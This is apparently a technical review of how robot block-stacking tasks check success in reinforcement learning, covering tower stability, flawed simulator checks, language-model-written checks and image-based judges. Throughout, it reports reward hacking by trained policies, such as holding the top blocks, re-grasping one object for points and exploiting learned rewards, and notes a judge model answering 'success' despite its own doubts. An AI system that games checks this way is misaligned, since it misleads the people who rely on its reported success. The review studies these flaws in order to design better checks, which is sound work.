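The table is for 4 cm blocks with *d* at 0.9 cm. The last column gives the angle at which the tower would topple if the surface under it were tilted. The two-block tower tips over as a whole, about the bottom block's lower edge. In the taller towers, the blocks above the bottom one tip about its upper edge.

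| Blocks in the tower | Joint centre of the blocks above the bottom one | Distance from the bottom block's edge | Tilt that topples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 cm | 1.1 cm inside | 21° |
| 3 | 1.35 cm | 0.65 cm inside | 9° |
| 4 | 1.8 cm | 0.2 cm inside | 2° |
| 5 | 2.25 cm | 0.25 cm outside | Falls on its own |

A four-block tower can stand but topple when the robot adds a fifth block, even if the robot places that block as accurately as the others. The top four blocks tip together over the edge of the bottom one. A check that allows an offset of up to 2 cm between neighbouring blocks can pass both the four-block and five-block towers, and so can a check with a limit of 1 cm.

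A pairwise tolerance of *w*/*n*, which is 0.67 cm for six 4 cm blocks, would rule out this kind of collapse. But it would also reject a tower that is straight except for a top block that is 1 cm off, even though that tower is quite secure.

The derivation assumes the worst case, with every offset in the same direction. If the directions are random, the errors partly cancel, and the joint centre of four blocks is typically about 1.4*d* from the centre of the block beneath, instead of 2.5*d*. A robot could still build a steadily leaning tower if it aims at the block below and always misses by the same amount in the same direction, for example because its camera is slightly misaligned. If it aims at a fixed point above the table, the same error shifts the whole tower sideways without making it lean.

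### Pairwise checks

Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's simulator for robot learning, has a task in which an arm puts a red cube on a blue one and a green cube on the red one. According to the usual account of the source file, terminations.py, the check allows a horizontal offset of up to 4 cm in each pair, limits how far the height difference may exceed 4.68 cm, and requires an open gripper. A configuration file published by Isaac Lab (2026) doesn't include these limits, so they are worth checking in a local copy of terminations.py. The configuration file starts each cube's centre 2.03 cm above the table, which would suit a cube about 4 cm wide, but the 4.68 cm height figure suggests a slightly larger one.

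With either width, the offset limit is close to a whole cube's width and far beyond the tipping point of a single pair. Suppose each cube is 2 cm to the right of the one below. The red cube alone would rest on the blue one, and the green on the red, but the combined centre of mass of the red and green cubes is 3 cm from the blue cube's centre, so the tower would fall within about a fifth of a second of being released. The check would therefore have only a few chances to pass, and perhaps none if the fingers open slowly.

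RLinf's *RL with IsaacLab* uses a version of this task for training, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It trains two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, both already trained on human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of GR00T N1.5 from 65.4% to 89.7% and that of π₀.₅ from 85.9% to 95.3%. RLinf again recommends tracking the "success once" metric, so these figures may include towers that later fell.

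The goal of Dexsuite's *Stack*, another three-cube task, is a "stable tower", but its success check requires only that the second cube is on the first and the third on the second, within tolerances.

ManiSkill's pyramid task shows why two-block rules don't always work for larger structures. In a neat pyramid, the blue cube's centre is 2 cm horizontally from the centre of each lower cube, so it lies exactly above an edge of each. Neither lower cube could safely support the blue cube alone, but the two can together because the support region includes the gap between them. A pairwise limit of half a cube's width would reject pyramids with the slightest error, so a looser limit is reasonable, though it needn't be as loose as the code's 6.2 cm.

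ManiSkill's code also accepts an upside-down pyramid, because it tests whether the cubes' heights differ but not which cube is higher. For example, the blue cube can be on the table with the red and green cubes side by side on top of it, over two opposite corners. Each upper cube's centre is 2 cm horizontally from the blue cube's centre and about 6 mm inside the blue cube's nearest edges, so the pyramid stays up and passes.

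The code also doesn't check whether the green cube is moving or held by the gripper. The arm could put the blue cube on the red one, hold the green cube in the air above them, and pass the check. Both cases follow from the code, but neither has turned up in a trained policy.

### A target position for every block

When each block has its own target, pairwise errors don't accumulate, because the code measures every offset from the same vertical line. Li, Jabri and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* to train a simulated arm to build towers of up to six 5 cm cubes. At each step, the arm received a reward of 1 for every block whose centre was less than 5 cm from its target.

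This tolerance is just strict enough on height to catch a block on the wrong level. If the blocks lie flat, such a block is at least 5 cm too high or too low, so it fails. Flat blocks that pass must therefore sit one to a level, in the right order. If the hand is also away and nothing is moving, they must form a real tower.

The horizontal tolerance is 5 cm, twice the offset at which a single block would tip. Six blocks with a steady shift of 1 cm can all be within 2.5 cm of their targets, but the tower falls because the number of blocks times the shift (*nd*) is 6 cm, which is more than the block width (*w*) of 5 cm. The check would pass until the falling blocks had moved outside the tolerance.

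The trained policy exploited a different weakness. Li and colleagues noticed that the robot never let go of the tower's top two blocks. This is an observed exploit, and the evidence is clearer than for the propped object in RGB-stacking, because the reward formula did not require the robot to release the blocks and so certainly rewarded held ones. It is unknown whether those towers would have stood unaided. Holding the top two blocks would make the task easier, since the four below could lean by up to 1.25 cm per block, compared with 0.83 cm in a free-standing tower of six.

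To make the hand move away from a finished tower, the team added a reward term that subtracts 1 depending on the hand's distance from the tower. According to the paper, the penalty applied when the hand was *more* than 10 cm away, which would punish the robot for leaving. This is presumably a mistake, given the stated aim. If the penalty instead applies when the hand is within 10 cm, an arm that holds a finished six-block tower earns 5 per step, and one that leaves it earns 6.

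The evaluation still checked only whether every block was within tolerance at the last step, so the success rates don't show how often the hand had moved away. The policy succeeded in 93% of attempts with four blocks, 84% with five and 75% with six. An earlier method by Nair and colleagues, which used human demonstrations, had reached 32% with six blocks after about 77 times as many training steps.

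Li and colleagues had to increase the number of blocks gradually during training because policies that started with six learned nothing useful. Their network passes information between the blocks in three rounds before choosing a movement. Cutting this to one round made little difference with four blocks (90% success) but reduced success with six to 40%. They suggest that information about the stability of many blocks needs more rounds to spread.

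In two of the four kinds of failure the paper describes, a complete six-block tower topples. In one, the robot starts again and runs out of time, and in the other, blocks fall off the table. Because success was judged at the last step, these attempts were correctly counted as failures. The paper doesn't separate towers that leaned too far from towers that the arm knocked over.

There is indirect evidence that stability was part of the problem. A policy trained on towers of one height could usually build a tower one block taller, but did much worse beyond that. It did better with the extra blocks when it could divide them among several shorter towers. These results fit the formula, in which the permitted shift per block shrinks as the tower grows, but a tall tower is also easier to bump into.

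### Overlap with a target shape

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) describes a benchmark in which a simulated robot with three fingers builds shapes from blocks. The score is the fraction of the target shape's volume that the blocks fill. The same formula works for towers, walls and irregular piles, so a designer doesn't have to write a separate check for each.

Overlap measures position more than balance. A block at the right height and facing the right way loses a fraction *x*/*w* of its overlap when it shifts sideways by *x* along one edge. The five-block tower from the table above has an average shift of 1.08 cm when its middle block is on target, so it scores 0.73 just before it falls. A perfectly straight tower 1.5 cm to one side of the target scores only 0.625.

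The benchmark can also turn the score into a yes-or-no reward, but the paper gives no threshold. The formula shows how strict the threshold would have to be. The cheapest way to make a tower unstable is to move its top block just over half a width to one side, which costs 1/(2*n*) of the total overlap. To reject this, the threshold must be at least

1 − 1/(2*n*)

or 0.75 for two blocks, 0.9 for five and 0.95 for ten. A fixed threshold that works for short towers will therefore accept unstable taller ones. Nor does overlap depend on what the fingers are doing, so a tower that they hold upright earns the same score as one that stands alone.

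One of the benchmark's tasks avoids part of this problem. The program drops some blocks, waits for them to come to rest, and uses the resulting pile as the target shape, so at least one arrangement of blocks in that shape can stand.

The policies that Ahmed and colleagues trained never stacked two blocks, so they never got far enough to exploit a leaning tower. The team tried three learning algorithms under three training schedules, with five runs of each. They used a hand-designed shaped reward because they saw no success with the sparse reward alone. The scores still stayed below 0.5 because the robot learned only to push the lower cube into place. The partial score made this failure easy to recognise, since one correctly placed block out of two should earn 0.5 for filling half the volume.

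### Height seen from above

In *Good Robot!*, Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2020) trained a robot to stack four cubes using images from a fixed colour and depth camera. The software converts each depth image into an overhead height map, in which each pixel covers about 2 mm by 2 mm and stores the height of the highest visible surface. Progress, *P*, is the height of the stack divided by the height of the goal, so a stack of two cubes has a progress of 0.5.

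At each turn, the robot chooses to grasp, push or place, and picks a location and an angle. The baseline reward was 1 for a successful grasp or placement and 0.1 for a successful push, whatever happened to the tower. With this reward, the robot completed 13% of trials. In one run, it kept picking up the same object and putting it back in the same spot. Its grasps succeeded 99% of the time, but it never finished a trial. This is an observed exploit of a shaped reward, since the robot earned a point for each successful grasp without building the tower.

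The main change was a rule called *situation removal*. An action that reduces progress, for example by knocking over the stack or taking a cube off the top, gets a reward of 0, and during training the scene is reset. This raised the average success rate across stacking and a similar row-making task from 13% to 94%. Multiplying the reward by *P*, so that an action earns more when the tower is taller, raised it to 97%.

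Neither change distinguishes a wobbly pair of cubes from a solid one. Both have a progress of 0.5 and earn the same immediate reward, even if the next placement will bring the wobbly pair down. Hundt and colleagues therefore tested a *trial reward*, which adds part of the reward from later actions:

*R*<sub>trial</sub> = *R* + 0.65 × (*R*<sub>trial</sub> of the next action)

If an action earns 0, its trial reward is also 0, so nothing earned after a collapse counts towards the actions before it. The last action of a completed trial earns double.

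Suppose the robot puts a second cube on the first. If it then grasps a third cube but topples the stack while placing that cube, the second cube's placement earns 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.5, or about 0.83. If it finishes the stack of four without a mistake, the same placement earns about 1.70. The robot can therefore learn to prefer well-balanced placements without a formula for balance.

The best stacking policy combined the trial reward with a filter that steers the robot away from actions certain to fail, such as grasping at empty air. It completed every trial in both sets of 100 simulated trials, and every trial on a real arm. So the rise from 13% to 100% came from several changes, mostly situation removal.

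The trial reward is a weak test of how well the fourth cube is placed, because the trial ends as soon as the stack is tall enough. If that cube leaves the tower barely balanced, no later action will reveal the problem.

An overhead depth image shows some evidence of a lean. If each block is shifted 0.9 cm from the one below, each lower block sticks out by four or five pixels. The policy receives the whole image and could learn to detect this, but the progress measure uses only the height, so a leaning tower gets the same score as a straight one.

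A camera image doesn't show the space under an overhang, so it can't show where two blocks touch or whether something else is propping up a block from below. A single image also doesn't show weight, friction or speed. Most of this is easy to guess from the visible edges when the blocks are equal cubes, but not when the objects are irregular.

Depth readings can be wrong too. jhu-lcsr's *"Good Robot!" Research*, the project's code page, notes that the real robot has to estimate block positions from depth values, "which can be inaccurate". In one real test of the row task, the robot made a correct row but the sensor missed it, a false negative that a sparse reward would have treated as a failure. According to the notes in Hundt, Killeen and colleagues' *2020 "Good Robot!" Paper Release*, the experimenter slid the row to the middle of the workspace, without changing its shape, so that the code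 would count it.

### Testing stability directly

In a simulator, the code can read every block's position and calculate whether a tower should stand. For equal cubes lying flat in a single column, it averages the positions of all the blocks above each block and tests whether the average is over that block's top face. This needs only a few lines of code and no extra simulation.

The calculation accepts some towers that a pairwise rule rejects. Suppose the second of three 4 cm cubes is centred 2.2 cm to the right of the first, so it would fall on its own. If the third cube is centred 1 cm to the left of the second, the combined centre of mass of the upper two is 1.7 cm from the first cube's centre, and the tower stands. A robot could build this tower only by steadying the second cube until the third was in place.

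Pyramids and bridges need a more general method because one block can rest on several others. The code treats the upward force at each corner of each contact area as an unknown that can't be negative. It then looks for a set of forces that balances the weight of every block without turning any of them. If no such set exists, the pile must fall. If blocks are tilted, the calculation must also include friction, and then a solution shows only that the pile *could* stand.

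Running the simulation forward without the robot, as suggested earlier for StackCube, is simpler and works for any shape. It would also show whether a tower needs the hand to stay up, as in the exploit that Li and colleagues found.

Taller towers need a slightly longer run because they topple more slowly. In the five-block example, the upper four blocks take about 0.27 seconds to tilt by 10 degrees, and would take about 0.6 seconds if their combined centre of mass were 0.1 mm past the edge. One second is enough for nearly all towers of this size. But the four-block tower in the table would pass a one-second check, even though a 2-degree tilt would topple it. The equilibrium calculation gives that tower's 2 mm margin directly, so a designer can require a larger one.

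When a robot has only images, a learned model can predict whether a stack will stand. In *ShapeStacks* (2018), Groth, Fuchs and colleagues simulated 20,000 stacks of simple shapes and trained image classifiers to label each one stable or unstable. They then used the predictions to build stable stacks. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) describes how the images are also labelled to show which object makes a tower unstable and which falls first.

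For cubes alone, the best classifier in that survey correctly classified 77.7% of simulated scenes and 74.7% of photographs of real stacked cubes. With cylinders and spheres included, the figures were 84.9% and 66.3%. An error rate of 15 to 34% is too high for a success check if exact positions are available, since the equilibrium calculation would make almost no mistakes on the same cubes. The classifier could still help a robot choose between possible placements, where a wrong prediction wastes one attempt.

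None of the tower rewards described above includes an equilibrium calculation, a forward run or a learned stability predictor. The trial reward in *Good Robot!* comes closest, because a collapse reduces the reward for the placements before it. None of the projects describes a policy that learned to build leaning towers because its check accepted them. The most likely place to find an example is among the towers that toppled after completion in the work of Li and colleagues. Calculating each tower's margin when it first passed the check would show whether it was already too far out of line or the arm brought it down.

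## Success checks written by language models or learned from images

People wrote nearly all the checks described so far by hand. A language model can instead turn a task description into code that reads positions and contacts from the simulator, as the hand-written checks do. A neural network can also judge success from camera images, which works on a real robot too, where exact positions aren't available. Anyone can work out which bad stacks a generated check accepts by reading its code, but finding out which ones a neural network accepts requires testing it.

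### A stacking check written by GPT-4

*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) describes ARCHIE, a system meant to turn a written description into a trained skill in one pass. The researchers used GPT-4 to write both the reward and the success check for ten tasks. In one of them, CubeStack, a simulated arm starts with a blue cube in its gripper and has to place it on a red cube nearby.

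GPT-4 didn't decide what "stacked" means. A person wrote the criteria in English, with distances, and GPT-4 translated them into code.

| What the person wrote | What GPT-4's code tests |
|---|---|
| Success needs the centres less than 5 mm apart horizontally | The same |
| Success needs a height difference of at most 25.5 mm | The same |
| Success needs the red cube within 5 mm of its starting position | Horizontal distance only |
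| Failure if the gripper loses contact with the blue cube | Failure if either finger loses contact |
| Failure if the red cube moves 5 mm or more | Left out |
| Failure if the cubes are farther apart than at the start | The same |

The differences do little harm. The code does not check the red cube's height, so it would accept the red cube on top of the blue one, but the arm could hardly build that stack without letting go of the blue cube, which ends the episode. The missing failure condition only lets an attempt continue after the arm knocks the red cube, and success still requires the red cube to be in its place.

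The height limit suggests that the cubes are 2.5 cm wide. If so, a blue cube standing beside the red one clearly fails, because their centers are 2.5 cm apart horizontally. A cube leaning on one of its bottom edges also fails once it tilts by more than about 2 degrees, because it then exceeds the height limit.

A cube still in the gripper passes the check. It doesn't have to touch the red cube, because the height limit allows a half-millimetre gap. Keeping hold of the cube is part of the description, so the successes in training were almost certainly held cubes. The policy was following the description rather than exploiting the check, but a high success rate still doesn't show that the robot can leave a stack standing.

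If the robot did let go, the stack would be secure. The blue cube's centre is at least 7.5 mm inside the red cube's edges, so the table would have to tilt by about 30 degrees to topple the blue cube. The limit rejects seven-eighths of the offsets at which the cube would stay balanced.

### The reward that came with it

The shaped reward is weaker than the check. It subtracts ten times the horizontal distance between the cubes and ten times their height difference, both in metres, and adds 1 for each finger touching the blue cube. The arm gets the same shaped reward for holding the blue cube against the red one's side as for centring it on top, because the penalty is 0.25 in both cases, from horizontal distance alone in the first and height difference alone in the second. To move the cube from one position to the other, the arm has to pass through positions with a lower reward.

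Only the bonus for passing the check separates them. ARCHIE sets this bonus to

10 × *T* × max(*B*, 1)

where *T* is the maximum number of steps in an episode and *B* is the sum of the positive reward terms at that step. With 1,000 steps and both fingers on the cube, the bonus is 20,000, while holding the cube for the whole episode earns at most 2,000. A policy that has found the stack therefore has little reason to keep hovering, unlike in FrankaCubeStack, where the settings could make hovering pay better.

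The two distance terms have the comment "manual" in the printed code. This suggests that a person wrote or adjusted them, although the paper describes the pipeline as unsupervised.

Turcato and colleagues report that the generated rewards led policies to complete all ten tasks, with high success rates in most. They don't report how often the generated checks were wrong, or whether anyone compared their results with what the robot had done.

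Such a comparison would also be useful for another of the ten tasks, in which the gripper starts by holding a blue cube on top of a red one. The robot has to let go, then push the two-cube tower 10 cm sideways by touching only the red cube. GPT-4's check requires both cubes to have moved far enough and to be within 1 cm of each other horizontally, but it doesn't test whether the robot has let go, so the robot could pass while holding the blue cube above the red one throughout. Friction alone probably wouldn't drag the red cube along, but a finger reaching below the blue cube could push it. This follows from the code, and the paper reports no policy that did it.

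The person's own success criterion didn't mention letting go either, although the instruction did. GPT-4 followed the criterion and didn't notice the gap.

### Generated rewards with official checks

Other systems generate only the reward and leave the success check unchanged. *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write reward code for 12 tabletop tasks in ManiSkill. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed four rewards and the system trained a policy on each. GPT-5 then used images of the results to describe what had gone wrong and revise the code.

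| Reward | Success rate | Match with the instruction, as rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Official success check alone | 17% | 0.28 |
| Official shaped reward | 74% | 0.68 |
| Eureka, which revises code using numbers only | 87% | 0.87 |
| RDA | 90% | 0.95 |

These averages cover tasks as different as rolling a ball and plugging in a charger, so they are of little use for judging stacking. Atasever and colleagues compared rewards on StackCube itself, and both of the rewards that models had helped write led to far more success at the end of the episode than ManiSkill's own reward.

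ManiSkill's official checks decided success in both Text2Reward and RDA. A better reward can make bad placements rarer without making the check reject them. RDA's image review might catch a finger propping up a cube, as a human observer caught the held cube in Text2Reward, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### How accurate is generated code?

*SEES* (2026) measured the accuracy of generated checks more directly, though not on stacking. It used GPT-5.6-Sol to write checks that supplied the sparse reward for RoboCasa365, a benchmark of everyday tasks. On 900 recorded attempts at 18 tasks, four measures of agreement with the official checks ranged from 95.9% to 98.2%.

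A generated check that agrees perfectly with an official check also repeats its mistakes. In their audit, Song and colleagues found 18 faults in RoboCasa365's checks, 17 of which were wrong acceptances. Many came from shared code that tests only contact and horizontal distance. That code counts fruit lying beside an overturned colander as being in it, which is much like accepting a block as stacked when it only touches the side of another.

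The audit is probably the more promising use of language models here. The model first writes down what the instruction requires and, separately, what the code accepts. It then builds scenes that should satisfy one but not the other. A second model looks at rendered images of each scene without access to the code. Two people reviewed the 61 reported faults and confirmed them all. The audit cost $0.78 in model calls per task and took about 18 minutes.

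One of those faults is in the task "stack blocks three". The test program placed three blocks so that each overhung the one below by an amount the check allowed. The check passed immediately, and the episode ended as a success. Within 60 milliseconds the stack was falling and the check no longer passed.

This confirms the tower calculations in simulation. The tower was built for the audit rather than by a trained policy, so this isn't an observed exploit. The repaired check requires the stack to stay up for one second.

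### Reward sketching

Researchers were learning rewards from images before they had language models write them. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked people to watch recordings of a real robot arm and draw a curve from 0 to 1 showing how close it was to finishing the task. A green band at the top marked the frames in which the task was done. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

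For the task of stacking a green object on a red one, people drew curves for 1,201 episodes. They usually agreed about which of two moments in an episode was better, but not about the exact values. The team therefore trained a network to rank frames instead of copying the numbers. When the curve was more than 0.2 higher at frame *y* than at frame *x*, training reduced the error

max(0, *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*) + 0.1)

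where *r* is the network's predicted reward. This error is zero once the better frame scores at least 0.1 more. A second error term, with ten times the weight, pushed the prediction above 0.9 for frames that people had marked as successful and below 0.7 for the rest.

Cabi and colleagues write that early policies often exploited "delusions", cases where the reward network gave a high reward to unwanted behaviour. People then drew reward curves for some of those episodes, and the team retrained the network and the policy. Each task usually needed two or three such rounds.

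These are observed exploits of a learned reward, but the paper doesn't describe them, so we don't know whether any involved a leaning or propped object. In the stacking task, a policy from the first round picked up the green object and dropped it. One from the second round tried to stack it, and one from the third succeeded. The improvement could come from a better reward, more training data or both.

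Whether the final network would accept a held object depends on how people drew the curves, and the paper gives no rule about letting go. The network would probably have trouble with a stack that is starting to fall, because it scores each frame separately and can't compare positions over time. Both points are inferences from the design.

A person judged success in the final tests, so errors in the learned reward could not raise the reported success rate. The policy stacked the objects in 60% of trials with familiar shapes and 40% of trials with harder or unseen ones. Each figure comes from only ten starting positions.

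### Vision-language models as judges

Instead of using the curves, more recent projects often have a vision-language model, which takes images and text, judge whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

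One source, ArmnetBench, includes stacking among its 12 tabletop tasks and shows each attempt from above, the front and the robot's wrist. On 300 of its recordings, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma-4-31B-it scored 0.78. *FailBench* doesn't separate stacking from the other tasks, and no recent detector appears to have a published false-positive rate for stacking alone.

Some evidence suggests that the errors lean toward answering "success". Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma's written reasoning often included a specific doubt, followed by the answer "success" anyway. On one failed stack, the reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." The researchers read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed procedure, so their findings can't show how often this happens.

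For manipulation in general, *Guardian* (2025) reports that its detector correctly classified 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones, so it accepted 24% of the failures. If a stacking policy early in training succeeded in 10% of its attempts, a detector with the same error rates would accept about 31% of all attempts, and 70% of those would be failures.

Extra training on robot failures doesn't reliably help. All five specialised detectors in *FailBench* scored below the general models they were built from, though two of the gaps were tiny. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that a trained detector reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of one robot model, but its advantage over the model it started from disappeared on unseen laboratories and robots. There, a random success scored higher than a random failure 89% of the time with the trained detector and 90% with the original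 model.

### What a camera can show of a stack

From some camera angles, a block beside another can look stacked on it. When a distant camera looks down at 45 degrees at two equal cubes, a cube on the table directly behind the other produces the same combined outline as a cube on top of it. Only the surfaces visible inside the outline differ. If one cube is red and the other green, the visible red area is twice as large when the red cube is on top as when it is behind, so a careful judge could tell the cases apart. If the cubes are the same colour, only shading and edges would help. A view from directly above distinguishes the two cases, because stacked cubes appear as one square and adjacent cubes as two.

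Overhang is harder to see. If an image covers 64 cm with 640 pixels, a cube whose centre is 1 mm inside the edge of its support is only two pixels away from where it would be with its centre 1 mm outside. Later frames show whether the cube balances if it is free to fall, but they don't help if a finger is holding it up, especially if the cube hides the finger.

These examples follow from geometry, and nobody appears to have tested judges on such pairs of stacks. The results in *FailBench* are consistent with the examples, though. Judges did well when they could see which object had moved, but no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on close contact. Cropping the images to the important region raised Gemini's average by only 2.3 percentage points.

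More cameras don't guarantee a more accurate check. In one recording from *FailBench*, grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers in one view, while two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and output "success".

*RoboReward* (2026) includes the closest tested parallel to a block that the robot is still holding. One attempt ended with the robot holding a toy monkey above a towel, and it had not clearly put the toy down. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave the attempt the highest score. Training on that reward would give a policy no incentive to release the toy.

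The wording of the task can leave the same gap. *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (2025) includes a tower task whose stated success condition is that the blocks are stacked in the order red, yellow, gray and green. A judge that applied those words literally could accept a leaning tower, or one the gripper was holding upright.

### Training against an image-based judge

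A designer can make a judge stricter by raising the confidence required to accept a stack. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model asked for a yes or no accepted too many failed attempts, so it counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced wrong acceptances. Like a tighter alignment tolerance, a higher threshold excludes more stacks, but nobody can calculate in advance which ones.

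Policies can learn to exploit vision-language models used to judge success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly task in which the reward predicted by such a model rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

For stacking, the clearest case is the decoy experiment by Luo and colleagues, but the fault there was that the robot stacked the wrong cube. A contact flag between the correct cube and the block would have caught it. No comparable experiment seems to have measured whether training makes leaning, propped or adjacent blocks more common.

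## What stricter criteria cost in learning

Adding a condition or lowering a limit would close most of the gaps in the checks above. But under a sparse reward, an attempt that fails the check gets no reward, however close it came. A policy can learn from such a reward only if its exploration sometimes reaches a state that passes, and each added condition can make those states rarer.

### How much rarer success becomes

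Suppose a check accepts any horizontal offset up to 5 cm, which is a circle of about 79 square centimetres. Lowering the limit to 3 cm shrinks the circle to about 28 square centimetres. An untrained arm that drops its block at random over a much larger area would then pass 36% as often. If it passed once in 10,000 attempts before, it would now pass about once in 28,000.

Requiring the robot to let go of the block lengthens the wait for a success. If the hand happens to end up 10 cm from the block in one in ten of those successes, a check that also requires that distance passes once in 280,000 attempts. At 7.5 seconds per attempt, the episode length Popov and colleagues used, one arm would need 24 days. A simulator running 4,096 scenes at once would cover the same attempts in about nine minutes of simulated time.

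A narrow limit also hinders learning less as the policy improves, and does most of its harm before the robot has learned anything. Suppose the arm's errors along each axis follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The arm lands within 5 cm of the target in 11.8% of attempts and within 3 cm in 4.4%. If the standard deviation falls to 1 cm, those figures rise to nearly 100% and 98.9%.

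Some stricter criteria would hardly hinder learning. If StackCube's disc of accepted offsets were shrunk to fit the lower cube's top face, the check would reject propped and falling cubes but no stack that stands by itself. FrankaCubeStack's limit hinders learning more, because it also rejects many sound stacks that the robot could have learned from.

Requiring the stack to stand for some time mostly delays the reward. If the check runs 20 times a second and the stack must stand for half a second, the reward arrives ten steps later. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, it is then worth about 90% as much. The scene also looks the same on the first of those steps as on the tenth, so the policy can't tell how close the reward is unless it also receives a timer.

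### Several placements in a row

Building a tower of six blocks takes five placements. If each placement succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the tower succeeds 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. If a stricter check lowers the success rate per placement to 80%, the tower's success rate falls to 33%.

The same calculation gives a much larger drop early in training. If a random placement has a 10% chance of passing with the 5 cm limit, it has a 3.6% chance with the 3 cm limit. The chance of completing the tower then falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 16.5 million.

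*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) presents the method by Nair and colleagues that Li and colleagues later beat on six blocks. Training used both demonstrations and rewards, and some runs also started episodes from states in the demonstrations. The table gives the median of the best success rates reached in several training runs.

| Blocks | What earned reward | Ordinary starts | Some starts taken from demonstrations |
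|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The whole tower | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | The whole tower | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | The whole tower | 1% | 54% |
| 4 | Each block in place | 91% | 73% |
| 5 | Each block in place | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | Each block in place | 4% | 32% |

When only the whole tower earned a reward, success fell from 99% with three blocks to 1% with four. Rewarding each block separately raised four-block success to 91%. Both versions used the same success check, which required every block to finish within 5 cm of its target, so the designers improved learning without accepting worse towers.

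A release requirement also doesn't make tall towers unlearnable. *Phasic Self-Imitative Reduction for Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* reports 95.5% success with six cubes under a check that required the hand to be 10 cm away. However, a simpler version of the method, which did not break hard goals into easier ones, never succeeded during training.

*Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019), which stacked two to four blocks, gave the robot an extra reward of 1 for moving its gripper away from a finished stack. An attempt counted as a success whether or not the gripper moved away. This gives the robot a reason to let go without making success rarer, but the success rate can't show whether it let go.

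### Four rewards for the same Lego stack

Popov and colleagues gave early evidence of how much guidance a policy needs to learn from a sparse check. They trained ten policies for each of several combinations of reward and starting position, and used the same test for a finished stack throughout.

| Reward | Both bricks start on the table | Some episodes start with a brick in the hand |
|---|---|---|
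| Stack only | No progress | No progress |
| Grasp and stack | Learns to grasp, but slowly | Some policies learn the full task |
| Reach, grasp and stack | Learns to grasp sooner, then stops improving | Better than from the table |
| All three, plus smooth terms for distance | Learns the full task | Learns it faster and more reliably |

They then started training episodes from states throughout the attempts of a controller that could already stack. This time the stack-only reward was enough. All the policies learned the full task within a million steps, which would take 16 robots less than an hour. Learning from scratch had taken up to ten million steps.

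The robot could therefore learn to pass the stack test, and the hard part was getting into a position to attempt it. A separate experiment supports this. When every episode began with the brick already in the hand, the stack-only reward produced its first successful policies after about 200,000 steps. But that result also depended on the learning algorithm. The original version, which updated its network once per step instead of 40 times, had made no visible progress on stacking after a million steps.

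These experiments varied the guidance but not the strictness of the success check, so they can't show how much harder a tighter tolerance or a release condition would have made learning. The fastest result also needed a controller that had already solved the task.

### Rewards in stages

A staged reward gives a separate reward for each part of a strict check. In RGB-stacking, for example, a final "leave" stage raised the reward from 0.8 to 1 as the gripper moved away. An arm that has just placed the object already receives most of the reward, and can discover the rest by moving away in small steps.

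*SkillS* (2022), which trains robots to combine skills they already have, uses a stricter formula for a similar condition:

*R*<sub>stack, leave</sub> = *R*<sub>stack</sub> × (1 − *R*<sub>reach</sub>)

*R*<sub>stack</sub> is 1 when the top cube is in place, within the same limits as in RGB-stacking's training reward, and *R*<sub>reach</sub> is 1 when the hand is close to that cube. The reward is 0 if the cube is in place but still in the hand. This removes any reason to keep holding the cube, but the robot gets no credit for a good placement until it also backs away.

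Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, report a result for StackCube itself. They started from OpenVLA, a large model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, and divided the task into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. The last stage ends only when the robot has released the cube and the cube stays in place. Each stage has a progress score Φ, and the reward at each step becomes

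*r* + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where *r* is the original sparse reward. This is the potential-based form that Krakovna and colleagues mentioned, so an arm that hovers without making progress earns approximately nothing from the added terms.

After training on demonstrations alone, the model stacked the cube in 12.0% of attempts. An earlier reinforcement learning method raised this to 64.0%, and the staged version reached 92.7%. Removing the signal for the placing stage lowered success by more than 20%, while removing the one for reaching or grasping lowered it less. Extra guidance seems to help most with placing, the last and most precise part of the task.

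The stages don't have to lead up to the goal in a fixed order. *Learning by Playing* (2018) gave the robot a set of side tasks, such as touching a block, staying away from it and moving it, each with its own simple reward. The stacking reward was sparse and strict, requiring that the upper block touch neither the robot nor the ground. DDPG, the algorithm that Popov and colleagues had extended, failed with the stacking reward alone. With the side tasks, the robot learned to stack reliably under the same check.

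### Tightening the tolerance during training

Another way to keep a strict limit learnable is to start with a loose one. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning* (2020) did this for an arm that moves its hand to a target. The accepted distance from the target started large, so that the arm earned reward often, and shrank continuously during training.

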